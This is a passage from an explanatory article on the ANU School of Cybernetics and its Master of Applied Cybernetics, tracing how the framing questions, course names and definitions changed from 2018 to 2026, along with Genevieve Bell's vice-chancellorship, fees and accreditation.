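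A fairer test would be quite cheap. Researchers could give several engineering teams the same brief for a delivery robot, with the six questions for half of the teams and an ordinary hazard checklist that takes as long to complete for the other half. Assessors who did not know which list each team had used could then count the serious problems each team found and check whether it changed its design as a result. The design changes matter more, because a team can write a thoughtful answer about wheelchair users and still build a robot that blocks the pavement.

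### From institute to School

ANU had set up 3Ai as an innovation institute alongside its established teaching and research. In 2021 the institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics, which took over the degree and describes itself as the university's first new school in nearly half a century. The school says it continues to "reference and refine" the institute's approach, including the six themes, which it calls the beginnings of a critical practice of engineering.

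In the 2027 application pack for the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, the description of a course on cybernetic practice lists autonomy, agency, assurance, how to decide metrics for success, and what the interface looks like. These are the same five questions that Bell was presenting in October 2018. The description omits intent, although the School treats it as important elsewhere. Most likely, somebody wrote the description early and nobody updated it. Teachers may well cover intent in class, but the wording is poor evidence that the School has refined its set of questions.

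The name of the framing course has changed more. In 2019 it was Fundamentals of a New Applied Science I (CECS6001). By 2020 students knew it as Question Framing, and it is now Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems (CYBN6001). In the 2021 outline, ANU defined cyber-physical systems as "systems with human, technological, and environmental components". In the 2026 outline, ANU uses the same words to define cybernetic systems, and "applied cybernetics" replaces "the new branch of engineering".

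The new name, "cybernetic", suits the definition better than "cyber-physical". A hospital that keeps all its records on paper has human, technological and environmental components, but few people would call it cyber-physical. Calling it cybernetic makes sense because its staff observe patients, treat them and observe them again. The wider term also makes it harder for engineers to treat people and their surroundings as outside their responsibility, which helps restore the missing question about context.

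The questions about autonomy and agency become less precise, however, when people are part of the system. Asking who can override a delivery robot has a clear meaning. In a hospital, where the system includes doctors and managers, the same question becomes one about how the organisation is run, which may be worth asking but is no longer specifically about AI.

The learning outcomes have moved in the same direction. In 2021 students had to show that they understood building blocks including data, algorithms, machine learning, AI and networks. The 2026 outcomes require them to evaluate the key concepts of cybernetic systems research and do not mention AI. Students still do the technical work in the other main course, Building Cyber-Physical Systems, which keeps the old term in its name and makes up half the units of the degree.

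Bell became the university's vice-chancellor in January 2024. During her term, ANU proposed moving to a new set of colleges, and the School now belongs to the College of Systems and Society. She led a plan to save about $250 million, which included compulsory redundancies. Staff at a meeting cheered the news of her resignation, according to AAP's *University vice chancellor steps down amid PR crisis*. Bell said in a statement on 11 September 2025 that she planned to take leave and then return to the School as a professor (Bishop, 2025, *Message from the Chancellor*).

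The ANU School of Cybernetics was still running the degree in late 2026. It had closed applications for 2027 and would admit at most 20 students. The first cohort had full funding, but a student starting in 2027 pays about $39,925 for the year, or $57,640 if they come from overseas, unless they win a scholarship. ANU still registers the degree as a research project, with the students as co-investigators.

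In 2017 the university promised a first wave of certified practitioners. The university now accredits the degree, but no outside body does. In the application pack, the School answers the question of whether the degree is in science or engineering by saying that it is in cybernetics.
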